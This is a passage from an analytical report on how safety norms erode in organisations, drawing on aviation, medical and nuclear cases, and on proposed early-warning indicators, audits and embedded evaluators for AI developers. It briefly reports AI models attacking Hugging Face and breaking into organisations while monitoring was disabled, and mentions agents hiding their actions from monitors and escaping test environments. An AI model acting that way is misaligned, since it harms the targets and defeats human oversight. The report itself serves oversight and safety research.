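| *Challenger* | Leon Ray's report, 1977 | Rogers Commission, 1986 | About 8 years | Seven deaths |
| Boeing | Test pilot's "catastrophic" finding, 2012 | Congress, 2019 | About 6 years | 346 deaths |
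| American research | Peter Buxtun's letter, 1966 | Official inquiry, 1972 | About 6 years | A whistleblower and the press |
| Bristol | Andrew Henderson's letter, 1986 | Visiting specialists, 1995 | About 8 years | Doctors' complaints and a child's death |
| OpenAI | Two employees' emails, months before July 2026 | State attorneys general, August 2026 | Months | An attack on another company |

These gaps don't measure how fast a standard fell. The Tuskegee study had already been running for decades when Buxtun objected, so his six years show only how long officials could ignore him. The German associations got from their petition to a compulsory law in about eight months. Judges who opposed what German doctors had done could not try them until 14 years after the petition, when Germany had lost the war. No authority has made the AI companies restore the promises they dropped.

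The body that normally supervised the work was seldom the first to act. The FAA relied on Boeing's own staff, the Public Health Service was running the Tuskegee study itself, and the Department of Health had heard about Bristol's results years before it intervened. More distant bodies, such as a presidential commission, Congress or a newspaper, usually forced the change. They were independent enough to blame the institution, but they knew little about it until somebody died or leaked documents. Except in Germany, standards were too low while independent authorities still existed, so political capture can't explain most of these cases.

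### What cases that ended badly can't show

Five of the cases are included because they ended badly, and the two AI cases because they attracted criticism, so the seven cases can't show how often erosion leads to disaster.

Investigators who study only disasters can't tell whether dropping a safety check made them more likely. Suppose 1,000 hospital units have the same check, and 400 let it lapse. Over ten years, eight of those 400 have a disaster, as do two of the other 600. Dropping the check made a disaster six times as likely, although 98% of the units that dropped it had no disaster. Now suppose 800 units let the check lapse, again with eight disasters among them and two among the other 200. The risk is 1% in both groups, so dropping the check made no difference. In both cases, the investigators would find that eight of the ten units that had disasters had dropped the check.

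Barkett and colleagues chose *Challenger*, Boeing and the nuclear accident at Three Mile Island because investigators had documented them exceptionally well, and because organisations that haven't failed don't release such records. They acknowledge that their cases show how the process works but not how often it ends in failure.

Hindsight can make a survey result look like a clearer warning than it was. In March 2010, reviewers surveyed workers on the *Deepwater Horizon*, an oil rig that exploded the next month, killing 11 people. According to *Changing Business as Usual*, by the national commission on the disaster, about 46% of the crew members surveyed felt that some of the workforce feared reprisals for reporting unsafe situations. But the reviewers also thought the rig "relatively strong" in many core aspects of safety management. They had visited three other rigs, and if crews there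 gave similar answers, the 46% was not much of a warning.

Sedlar, Irwin and colleagues (2023) reviewed research from many dangerous industries in *A qualitative systematic review on the application of the normalization of deviance*. They searched four databases in February 2021, found 147 papers after removing duplicates, and kept 33. Fourteen were about healthcare, and the others covered fields such as oil and gas, nuclear power, rail, aviation and firefighting. The reviewers sorted the papers' content into seven themes, including production pressure, leadership and a lack of bad consequences, and combined these into a model of how deviance becomes normal.

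Barkett and colleagues cite this review as consistent evidence of the same dynamics in every sector it examined. But Sedlar and colleagues found the papers by searching for "normalization of deviance" and similar terms, so the papers were bound to discuss it. They counted 21 papers that used secondary data and seven more based on case studies, though their counts add up to 34 papers rather than 33. Some of the healthcare papers analysed malpractice claims, which patients bring only when they believe something has gone wrong. The idea that people become used to a risk appeared in eight of the nine papers on energy and process industries but in only three of the 14 on healthcare. One person did all the coding, and Sedlar and colleagues call their model "preliminary and untested".

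The review therefore still has the selection problem, although some of the work it describes comes closer to avoiding it. One group counted the anomalies that NASA reported on shuttle missions, including those that ended safely, and found that reports declined before both the *Challenger* and *Columbia* accidents. They thought NASA had probably come to accept the anomalies instead of fixing them. Another paper studied ordinary railway work and found that on some journeys drivers routinely travel the whole way under caution signals. According to a third, shortcuts in the oil and gas industry rarely cause serious safety problems. If that is true more widely, most exceptions that become routine never lead to a disaster.

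### Anaesthetists raise their own standard

American anaesthesia is a useful comparison because the profession raised its standards. Until the 1980s, some anaesthetists would leave the operating theatre for a break while a machine kept the patient breathing. Eichhorn (2020), in *ASA 1986 Monitoring Standards Launched New Era of Care, Improved Patient Safety*, describes how the profession ended this practice. He chaired the Harvard committee that wrote the first version of the new rules.

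Anaesthetists made up 3% of the medical faculty at Harvard's nine teaching hospitals but accounted for more than 12% of the malpractice payouts. *From the Literature* (Eichhorn, Cooper and colleagues, 1987) reports that Harvard insured itself, and that its insurer's questions about whether such accidents were preventable led a committee to review past claims. In 1985, Harvard required an anaesthetist to be present throughout anaesthesia, to measure blood pressure and heart rate at least every five minutes, and to monitor breathing and circulation continuously. The department expected resistance but met none, according to *Standards for patient monitoring during anesthesia at Harvard Medical School* (1986).

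The American Society of Anesthesiologists adopted similar rules nationally in October 1986. At first it encouraged but did not require pulse oximeters, which measure oxygen in the blood, because not every hospital had them. It made them compulsory in 1989. Most anaesthetists already followed some version of the rules, so the society was changing the written standard to match good practice and bringing the others up to it.

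The society deliberately called these rules "standards" rather than guidelines. Eichhorn explains that a doctor who wilfully ignored one and injured a patient would certainly lose in court. The rules allowed for unusual circumstances, but anyone who departed from them now had to justify it. At Thiokol, by contrast, the engineers who wanted to keep to tested conditions had to justify doing so.

Anaesthesia probably became much safer, though it is hard to say how much the standards contributed. Eichhorn cites a review that found serious accidents at Harvard had fallen more than fivefold, and says that malpractice premiums for its anaesthetists fell by 66% between 1986 and 1991. Insurers had no reason to be generous, so the lower premiums are good evidence of fewer or less costly accidents. Nobody ran a controlled trial, which Eichhorn says would have been unethical. Better monitoring equipment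 was also spreading at the time, so some of the improvement would probably have happened without the standards.

### Nuclear operators inspect one another

In March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. According to Barkett and colleagues, operators there had become used to handling small faults informally, and they misread the plant's instruments when a valve stuck open. A presidential commission told the industry to set and police its own standards of excellence, as well as obeying stricter government rules. That December, the companies that ran America's nuclear plants founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO).

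*Changing Business as Usual* describes how INPO worked about thirty years later. Every two years, a team of about 20 people inspected each site. Many were on loan from other nuclear companies, and these visiting evaluators couldn't come from the company under inspection. INPO graded each site from 1 (the best) to 5. Once a year, its president showed all the grades to the companies' chief executives in a private room, and anyone whose plant had received a 4 had to explain why on the spot. One chief executive called this "management by embarrassment", according to Taylor and Wolak's *A Comparison of Government Regulation of Risk* (2012).

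From late 1984, INPO's inspectors reported serious problems at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, where some employees were asleep on the job. INPO was dissatisfied with the company's response and kept returning, but it couldn't close the plant itself. The government's Nuclear Regulatory Commission eventually ordered a shutdown. An industry panel then condemned the company's recovery plan, and by 1988 several executives had lost their jobs. Even this relatively successful system took more than three years to deal with a company that resisted it.

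American nuclear plants performed much better after 1979. Taylor and Wolak report that the risk of an unplanned shutdown fell, most of all at the worst plants, and that output rose from less than half of capacity in the early 1970s to almost 91% in 2010. They think INPO was a major reason, but they also credit changes in government oversight, mergers that put more plants under experienced operators, and new payment schemes that rewarded reliability.

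INPO has also struggled with independence and candour. Its founders wanted outsiders on the board but chose industry executives because they worried that the industry wouldn't accept outsiders. Joseph Rees, who wrote a book about INPO, noticed that its early reports were oddly mild. INPO was sending them to the whole industry, and chief executives were nervous about what they might reveal. INPO later sent each report only to the company concerned, which made the reports more frank but left the public unable to judge the plants.

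### Who pays for an accident

Both industries acted only after people had been hurt or a plant had failed, so they didn't raise their standards simply because they were more conscientious than NASA or Boeing. According to the APSF Newsletter's *ASA Panel Examines Improved Anesthesia Mortality/Morbidity*, Jeffrey Cooper, who worked on the Harvard standards, gave lawyers some indirect credit, saying that lawsuits had caused an economic crisis, which led to research on safety. Anaesthetists also feared that outsiders would impose rules if they didn't write their own.

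Insurance made careless work expensive. Harvard's insurer could see a pattern across nine hospitals, where an anaesthetist in one of them might have seen only bad luck. Nuclear companies jointly owned an insurer that charged less for plants with top INPO grades. It required its customers to belong to INPO or show equivalent oversight. Boeing's contract with Southwest had the opposite effect, because it penalised Boeing if the regulator required simulator training.

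Nuclear companies also had reason to worry about one another's accidents. After Three Mile Island, the head of Detroit Edison told his fellow chief executives that each licensed operator was "a hostage of every other licensee". Taylor and Wolak explain that the country could produce electricity in other ways, so one bad accident might close every nuclear plant. World Nuclear News' *Nuclear power a leader in safety* reports that the Deepwater Horizon commission likewise thought an industry's reputation depends on its "lowest-performing members". Devanney, a blogger who is scathing about the nuclear regulator, argues that the Price-Anderson Act, which governs liability for nuclear accidents, effectively made the companies insure one another.

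Price regulation also limited what a nuclear company could gain by taking risks. While regulators let it recover its reasonable costs through electricity prices, it could pay for safety without losing out to a careless rival. Taylor and Wolak warn that this is changing as more plants sell power on open markets. A plant spends about $15 to produce a megawatt-hour, but in Texas in the summer of 2011 the price at times reached $3,000. Prices like that are a strong reason to keep running a reactor whose safety is in doubt. AI developers are closer to the plants selling on open markets, because they compete for the same customers and have no regulated price that covers the cost of caution. This makes Anthropic's worry about pausing alone easier to understand, and suggests that an AI version of INPO would need some way to stop careful companies from losing business to careless ones.

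The nuclear and anaesthesia cases are also subject to selection, since people remember them for having worked. *Changing Business as Usual* gives two examples of self-policing that failed when the government did not intervene. In 2004, the US financial regulator let large investment banks assess their own risks under a voluntary programme, and four years later the regulator's chairman called the programme "fundamentally flawed". Power companies opposed federal rules on toxic coal ash and followed a voluntary plan instead. In 2008, a dam in Tennessee gave way and released more than a billion gallons of the ash.

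## Early-warning indicators for AI developers

Harvard's insurer held the claims from nine hospitals, so it noticed how often anaesthesia went wrong. Nobody holds comparable records for AI developers, and it would be unwise to wait for accidents to supply them. An early-warning indicator is something measurable that changes before harm occurs and signals that standards are weakening. The historical cases suggest six candidates: exceptions granted to safety rules, the time from an anomaly to a halt, the burden of proof at launch reviews, anonymous staff surveys, departures of safety staff, and access for outside evaluators.

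### Looking for problems or for reassurance

Woods (2005), in *Creating Foresight*, used the loss of *Columbia* to identify signs of trouble that an organisation could look for in itself, such as treating past success as a reason for confidence and failing to revise an assessment when new evidence comes in. Woods also argued that an organisation must sometimes give up production to reduce a risk before it knows how serious the risk is. Some of these sacrifices will prove unnecessary, so a company that has never halted work over a false alarm is probably waiting for too much evidence before it acts.

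*Culture and Behaviour in the English National Health Service* (Dixon-Woods and colleagues, 2014) reported a study that included more than 650 hours of observation in hospitals and general practices. Leaders in some organisations practised what the researchers called "problem-sensing", which meant looking for weaknesses and using informal sources, such as conversations with staff, as well as statistics. Leaders elsewhere were "comfort-seeking", meaning they wanted reassurance that all was well and could dismiss critical staff as whiners.

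Whichever indicator a company uses, outsiders should also ask what it did after the last bad reading, because two companies could collect the same figures and respond differently. Bristol's surgeons, for example, counted their patients' deaths carefully but kept operating.

### Exceptions to safety rules

A company could log every time someone waives, postpones or narrows a safety requirement, along with the reason, the approver and an expiry date. The most revealing figure would probably be the share of exceptions whose only justification is an earlier exception. NASA's reviewers relied on such precedents when they accepted O-ring damage. Company staff would have to keep the log, but an outside auditor could check it against a random sample of tests and releases.

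AI developers already make exceptions that belong in such a log. Gioino (2026), in *We can't trust them completely*, reports that OpenAI had "intentionally not enabled" its safeguards during the test that led to the attack on Hugging Face. Anthropic's models were running without the monitoring the company uses on public versions when they broke into three organisations. Alan Chan, a researcher at GovAI, said that switching safeguards off was "potentially a factor" in some recent incidents, though he didn't say which.

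Some of these exceptions are justified. Testers measuring how well a model can hack have to stop it from refusing, or they will only measure its refusals. But this doesn't justify switching off the monitoring that would detect the model leaving the test, so a log should record disabled refusals and disabled monitoring separately.

A low count of exceptions can be misleading, because a company may have few rules to waive or may have rewritten a rule so that what was an exception last year is now allowed. The log therefore has to include changes to the rules. Comparing a company with its own past is usually more reliable than comparing it with a rival that has different rules.

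### Time from an anomaly to a halt

One indicator is the time from when a person or a monitor first records that something is wrong to when the work stops. Recording when someone with the authority to halt the work heard about the problem helps separate slow communication from slow decisions. OpenAI had its first signals weeks before the July 2026 attack. At Bristol, about five years passed between Bolsin's first warnings and the end of the operations. Incident logs contain the times, so a company could calculate these intervals itself and an outside evaluator could check them.

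Averages would hide the worst cases. Suppose a company has ten alerts in three months, halts the work within an hour for nine of them, and leaves the tenth open for six weeks. The median time to a halt is still under an hour, and so is the average for closed alerts, because it excludes the tenth. To reveal such cases, the company would have to report its longest delay and every alert still open.

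When a company tracks how long it takes to respond to an anomaly, whoever decides what counts as an anomaly also decides when the delay starts. The booster project at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center had stopped classing O-ring erosion as an anomaly, so it would have had no delay to report. Many anomalies don't justify stopping work, so a company also needs to record why it carried on.

### The burden of proof at launch reviews

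An auditor could read the minutes of each launch review and record what happened when the evidence was inconclusive. If the launch went ahead because nobody had proved it dangerous, the burden of proof was on the critics, as it was on Thiokol's engineers before the Challenger launch in 1986.

Barkett and colleagues recommend practices that would make warning signs easier to count. Managers would have to answer every safety objection in writing, and objections would be escalated through people who aren't responsible for the schedule. Before each wider stage of a model's release, the company would have to produce evidence that it was safe. An auditor could then count how many objections received an answer based on evidence, and how many launches were delayed because the evidence was inconclusive.

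Judging review minutes is partly a matter of opinion, so two auditors should score them separately. Even then, they can agree often just by chance. If each auditor marked 80% of reviews at random as having put the burden of proof in the right place, they would still agree on about 68% of the reviews (0.8² + 0.2²).

Meeting minutes leave out arguments that people settled beforehand, and managers who expect an audit can write the minutes with the auditor in mind. If a company never delays a launch, its reviewers may be timid, or its engineers may be withdrawing doubtful launches before review.

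### Anonymous staff surveys

An outside body could ask staff every year whether they have felt pressure to approve something unsafe and whether they would be afraid to report a concern. Boeing's survey on undue pressure gave this kind of warning almost two years before the first MAX crash. A single survey, like the one on the *Deepwater Horizon*, is hard to interpret without others to compare it with, so AI companies would all need to use the same questions every year.

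A survey could also test one of the claims in the dispute over OpenAI's dismissals. Wang wrote that anyone at the company who raised concerns or worked closely with outside safety groups "could be next", according to KJZZ. OpenAI denies dismissing people for raising concerns. Whichever side is right, a survey would show how many of Wang's former colleagues fear dismissal for those reasons.

The main difficulty is that some people won't answer the survey. Suppose 180 of a company's 300 safety staff respond, and 36 of them (20%) say they would be afraid to report a concern. If none of the 120 who didn't respond is afraid, the true share among all safety staff is 12%, and if all of them are, it is 52%. A falling response rate may also be a warning sign. The outside body shouldn't publish results for small teams, because a manager could guess who gave which answer.

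### Departures and reassignments

To track how many people leave safety work, a company should start with a fixed list of everyone doing that work on a given date. A year later, it records who still does it, who has moved to other work, who resigned and whom it dismissed, and compares these figures with those for other technical staff of similar seniority. Personnel departments have all the data, and outsiders could put together a rough version from the author lists of published papers.

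Chance has a large effect on how many people leave a small team in a given year. Suppose a company has 40 safety staff, and 15% of its technical staff leave in a normal year. It should expect to lose six of the 40, but by chance alone it will lose ten or more in about one year out of 15. Among five such companies, there is about a 29% chance that at least one has a year like that, and journalists will write about that company rather than the others.

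The historical cases support this indicator less well than the others. Buxtun's was a single departure, which cannot establish a rate, and Thiokol's critics were still in their jobs the night before the launch. Barkett and colleagues suggest reading the accounts of former AI employees together, because agreement among independent accounts would support the case for erosion. But these accounts are only partly independent, since former colleagues read one another's posts and often talk to the same journalists.

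Staff turnover can be a misleading sign of whether safety norms are eroding. Employees with concerns may stay because their shares haven't vested, and a team with no complaints can lose its staff to a rival that is hiring heavily.

### Access for outside evaluators

Evaluators can report how many days they spent inside a company, whom they could question without permission, which requests the company refused, and whether it could block publication. Outside oversight differed greatly across the industries in the earlier cases. INPO could send a full team to each nuclear site, while the Boeing employees doing work delegated by the FAA heavily outnumbered the FAA engineers who oversaw them.

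Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI, reports in *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) that the outsiders who investigated the Hugging Face attack had six days on site in total. The investigators had so much material to read that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they said had "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers".

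Evaluators can have good access to models but no access to the meetings where people decide what to do about those models. Timing can also mislead, because a company may give outsiders more access after a scandal, when its standards are already recovering. The INPO example suggests that evaluators may write more frankly when they don't publish everything, so the most public arrangement isn't always the most informative.

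### What a flag is worth

Suppose that 20% of organisations are seriously eroding, and that an indicator flags 80% of them but also 30% of the rest. Out of 100 organisations, it would flag 16 of the 20 that are eroding and 24 of the 80 that aren't. Only 16 of the 40 flagged organisations, or 40%, would really be eroding. In general, if *p* is the share of organisations that are eroding, *s* the share of those that the indicator flags, and *f* the share of the others that it flags, the chance that a flagged organisation is eroding is

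*ps* / (*ps* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

| What the indicators show | Chance of serious erosion |
|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 20% |
| One indicator, no flag | 7% |
| One indicator, flag | 40% |
| Two flags from independent indicators | 64% |
| Two flags from indicators that move together | 47% |

Two flags are weaker evidence of erosion when the indicators share a cause. Fast growth, for instance, could increase both exceptions and departures at a healthy company. The last row uses a two-in-three chance that the second indicator will flag a healthy organisation the first has already flagged, and a nine-in-ten chance for an eroding one.

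Adding more indicators makes a false alarm more likely if a single flag is enough to trigger one. With six independent indicators like this one, a healthy organisation has an 88% chance of at least one flag. Requiring at least four of the six flags would still catch 90% of eroding organisations, and about 76% of the alarms would be correct. Real indicators would do worse because they are not independent. Fear among staff would affect the survey, the departures and the honesty of the exceptions log at the same time.

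The result also depends heavily on the starting figure of 20%, and nobody knows the true figure for AI companies. If safety norms are eroding at half of them, a company with one flag has a 73% chance of being among those, but the chance falls to 12% if norms are eroding at 5% of them. A company's critics and defenders may assume different starting figures, and so can draw different conclusions from the same flag without either making a mistake.

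### The AI Safety Index and proposed audits

The best-known regular measurement is the *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. For the July edition, seven experts graded nine companies using 37 indicators in six areas. One area, governance and accountability, covers company structure and whistleblower protection.

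| Company | Overall, July 2026 | Previous edition | Governance and accountability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | B |
| OpenAI | C | C+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | C− |
| Meta | D+ | D | D+ |
| Z.ai | D− | D | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− | D− | D− |
| xAI | F | D | F |
| DeepSeek | F | D | F |
| Mistral | F | Not graded | F |

OpenAI's drop means little, because its score of 2.28 is just under the 2.3 that corresponds to a C+. More importantly, the reviewers judged that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned pledges to pause. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) took this to suggest that the voluntary system had begun to erode before governments had a durable replacement.

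The institute relies on public material and on what companies tell it, which it can't verify. It concedes that its method "may undervalue crucial but hard-to-measure factors such as safety culture". Its survey goes to the companies rather than to their staff, so it can't replace an anonymous staff survey.

The July edition provided a small test by chance, because the institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June, after OpenAI's first warning signs and before the attack. It ranked OpenAI first on risk assessment, so the grades gave no warning. But a reviewer had noticed that outside testing of OpenAI's models finished only after the models had been widely used inside the company, and the institute advised OpenAI to assess the risks of internal use before that use began. That criticism was close to the real weakness, but it is easy to pick out in hindsight because the reviewers criticised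 every company.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that auditors examine the whole company, including its governance records and how it allocates computing power, and interview staff. Records of that allocation could show whether OpenAI was on course to keep its promise of computing power to the Superalignment team.

The proposal has four levels of assurance. The first matches the best current practice, in which auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them about a particular system. At the second, which Brundage and colleagues recommend as a near-term goal for the leading developers, auditors see more confidential information and rely less on the company's statements. At the fourth, auditors could rule out serious deception by the company, but nobody yet knows how to carry out the top two levels. Some of the co-authors work for organisations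 that would do such audits, including METR and Apollo Research, so they have a stake in the proposal as well as experience of the work.

### Embedded evaluators since September 2026

In September 2026, Anthropic promised to place outside evaluators inside the company, and Altman said OpenAI would do the same, with "employee-like access". Until then, companies had kept much tighter control. For example, OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the text of METR's (2026) evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol before METR published it in June.

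Anthropic's first choice was Accenture, a consultancy it already ran a joint business group with. Anthropic itself pays for the work. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that a group of evaluators had argued against such commercial ties in an open letter.

In October, Anthropic gave six METR employees office space and roughly the same access as its own risk-assessment teams. Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes about the company's risks, incidents and practices, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. It can require narrow redactions, but METR may say publicly whether it thinks they were justified.

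OpenAI named its four evaluators on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The table compares the arrangements at both companies. Some of OpenAI's terms come from Mowshowitz's quotations or descriptions.

| Company and evaluator | Subject | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: METR | Risks, incidents and company practices | No customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture |
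| Anthropic: Accenture | Testing models and their behaviour | Anthropic pays, and the two are business partners |
| Anthropic: SecureBio | The biological and chemical part of a risk report | Needs Anthropic's approval to publish |
| OpenAI: Apollo Research | Whether models covertly undermine control | Can publish what staff say only if OpenAI confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently |
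| OpenAI: METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run | Narrower than METR had proposed |
| OpenAI: Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Can't publish results for models used only internally |
| OpenAI: Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Mainly serves OpenAI's researchers |

OpenAI's terms are better than June's in one respect that outsiders can check. OpenAI may ask Apollo Research to remove confidential information, but not to remove a finding simply because it is unfavourable. Apollo can also say when OpenAI has declined to confirm something that staff told Apollo.

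These terms still suit the study of models better than the study of an organisation. Evidence of pressure and fear comes mostly from conversations, and Apollo will find that evidence the hardest to publish. Sydney Von Arx, the founder of a safety research group, thought only two of OpenAI's four evaluators could talk to employees, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI answered that no standards for such work exist yet, that it expects to deepen its relationships with the evaluators, and that they can ask to speak to staff it hasn't approved in advance.

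Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes an initial six-week stay. Transluce and OpenAI hope to follow it in early 2027 with a longer one that would cover how test results affect decisions to release a model. That would let an outsider see much more clearly who carries the burden of proof.

Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that Anthropic compares its scheme to bank supervision, in which regulators station examiners inside the largest banks. But unlike banks, which can't choose or dismiss their state-employed examiners, AI companies still choose their evaluators. This gives evaluators who want to be invited back a reason to soften their criticism.

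### Legal protection for whistleblowers

Several of these indicators depend on staff being willing to talk. According to the Future of Life Institute, only Anthropic and OpenAI had published a whistleblowing policy by June 2026, while Meta and Google DeepMind had shared details of theirs. The institute considered Meta's policy reasonable but thought the company undermined it by enforcing a non-disparagement agreement, which bars someone from criticising the company.

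California's SB 53 protects AI company employees from retaliation if their job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. It covers reports of company activities that they have reasonable cause to believe pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, and reports that the company has broken SB 53. Large developers must give these employees an anonymous way to report internally.

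The protection has gaps. An engineer on a product team who notices a danger may not count as a covered employee. The law protects reports to the state's attorney general, to federal authorities and to certain people within the company, but doesn't list journalists or outside evaluators.

From 2027, California's attorney general is due to produce a yearly summary of reports from covered employees. The summary will be a new indicator, though a low number of reports could mean either that little is wrong or that few people dare to use the law.

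### Managed numbers, better reporting and missing proof

Companies will try to look good on whatever outsiders measure. If managers' bonuses depend on the time from an anomaly to a halt, for example, staff will probably record fewer anomalies. For this reason, Brundage and colleagues want auditors to choose their own measures rather than check the ones a company has picked. It also helps to pair indicators so that cheating on one shows up in another. An evaluator who can read the monitors' raw records will notice if alerts keep rising while officially recorded anomalies fall.

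A company may also report more incidents because it has become better at finding them. Suppose it has 100 incidents one year and finds 20, then has 80 the next year and finds 40. Its reports have doubled although its incidents have fallen.

An independent search can help to estimate how many incidents a company's monitors miss. Say the monitors find 40 incidents in a set of records, and an evaluator searching the same records finds 30, of which 15 are on the company's list. The company found half of the evaluator's incidents, so it probably found about half of all the incidents, which would put the total at around 80. Biologists use the same method to estimate the number of fish in a lake. The estimate will be too low if both searches find the obvious incidents and miss the subtle ones, which is likely when AI agents try to hide what they are doing.

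Nobody has validated any of these indicators on AI companies, and that will remain true for some time. If safety norms were eroding at two of the nine companies in the AI Safety Index, an indicator that flagged four companies at random would include both about 17% of the time. Flagging four companies and catching both would therefore be only weak evidence that an indicator works.

Results from other industries may not carry over to AI developers. Barkett and colleagues point out that people in AI safety are much more aware of these risks than people at NASA or Boeing were. That awareness might lead them to report more pressure in a survey even if their company were no worse.

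Researchers could still test the indicators on more frequent events. For instance, they could check whether teams that grant more exceptions later have more escapes from test environments, which would let them compare many teams instead of nine companies. Evaluators could also announce in advance which readings they would treat as an alarm, as a sequential test would have required at Bristol, and then publish both false and correct alarms.
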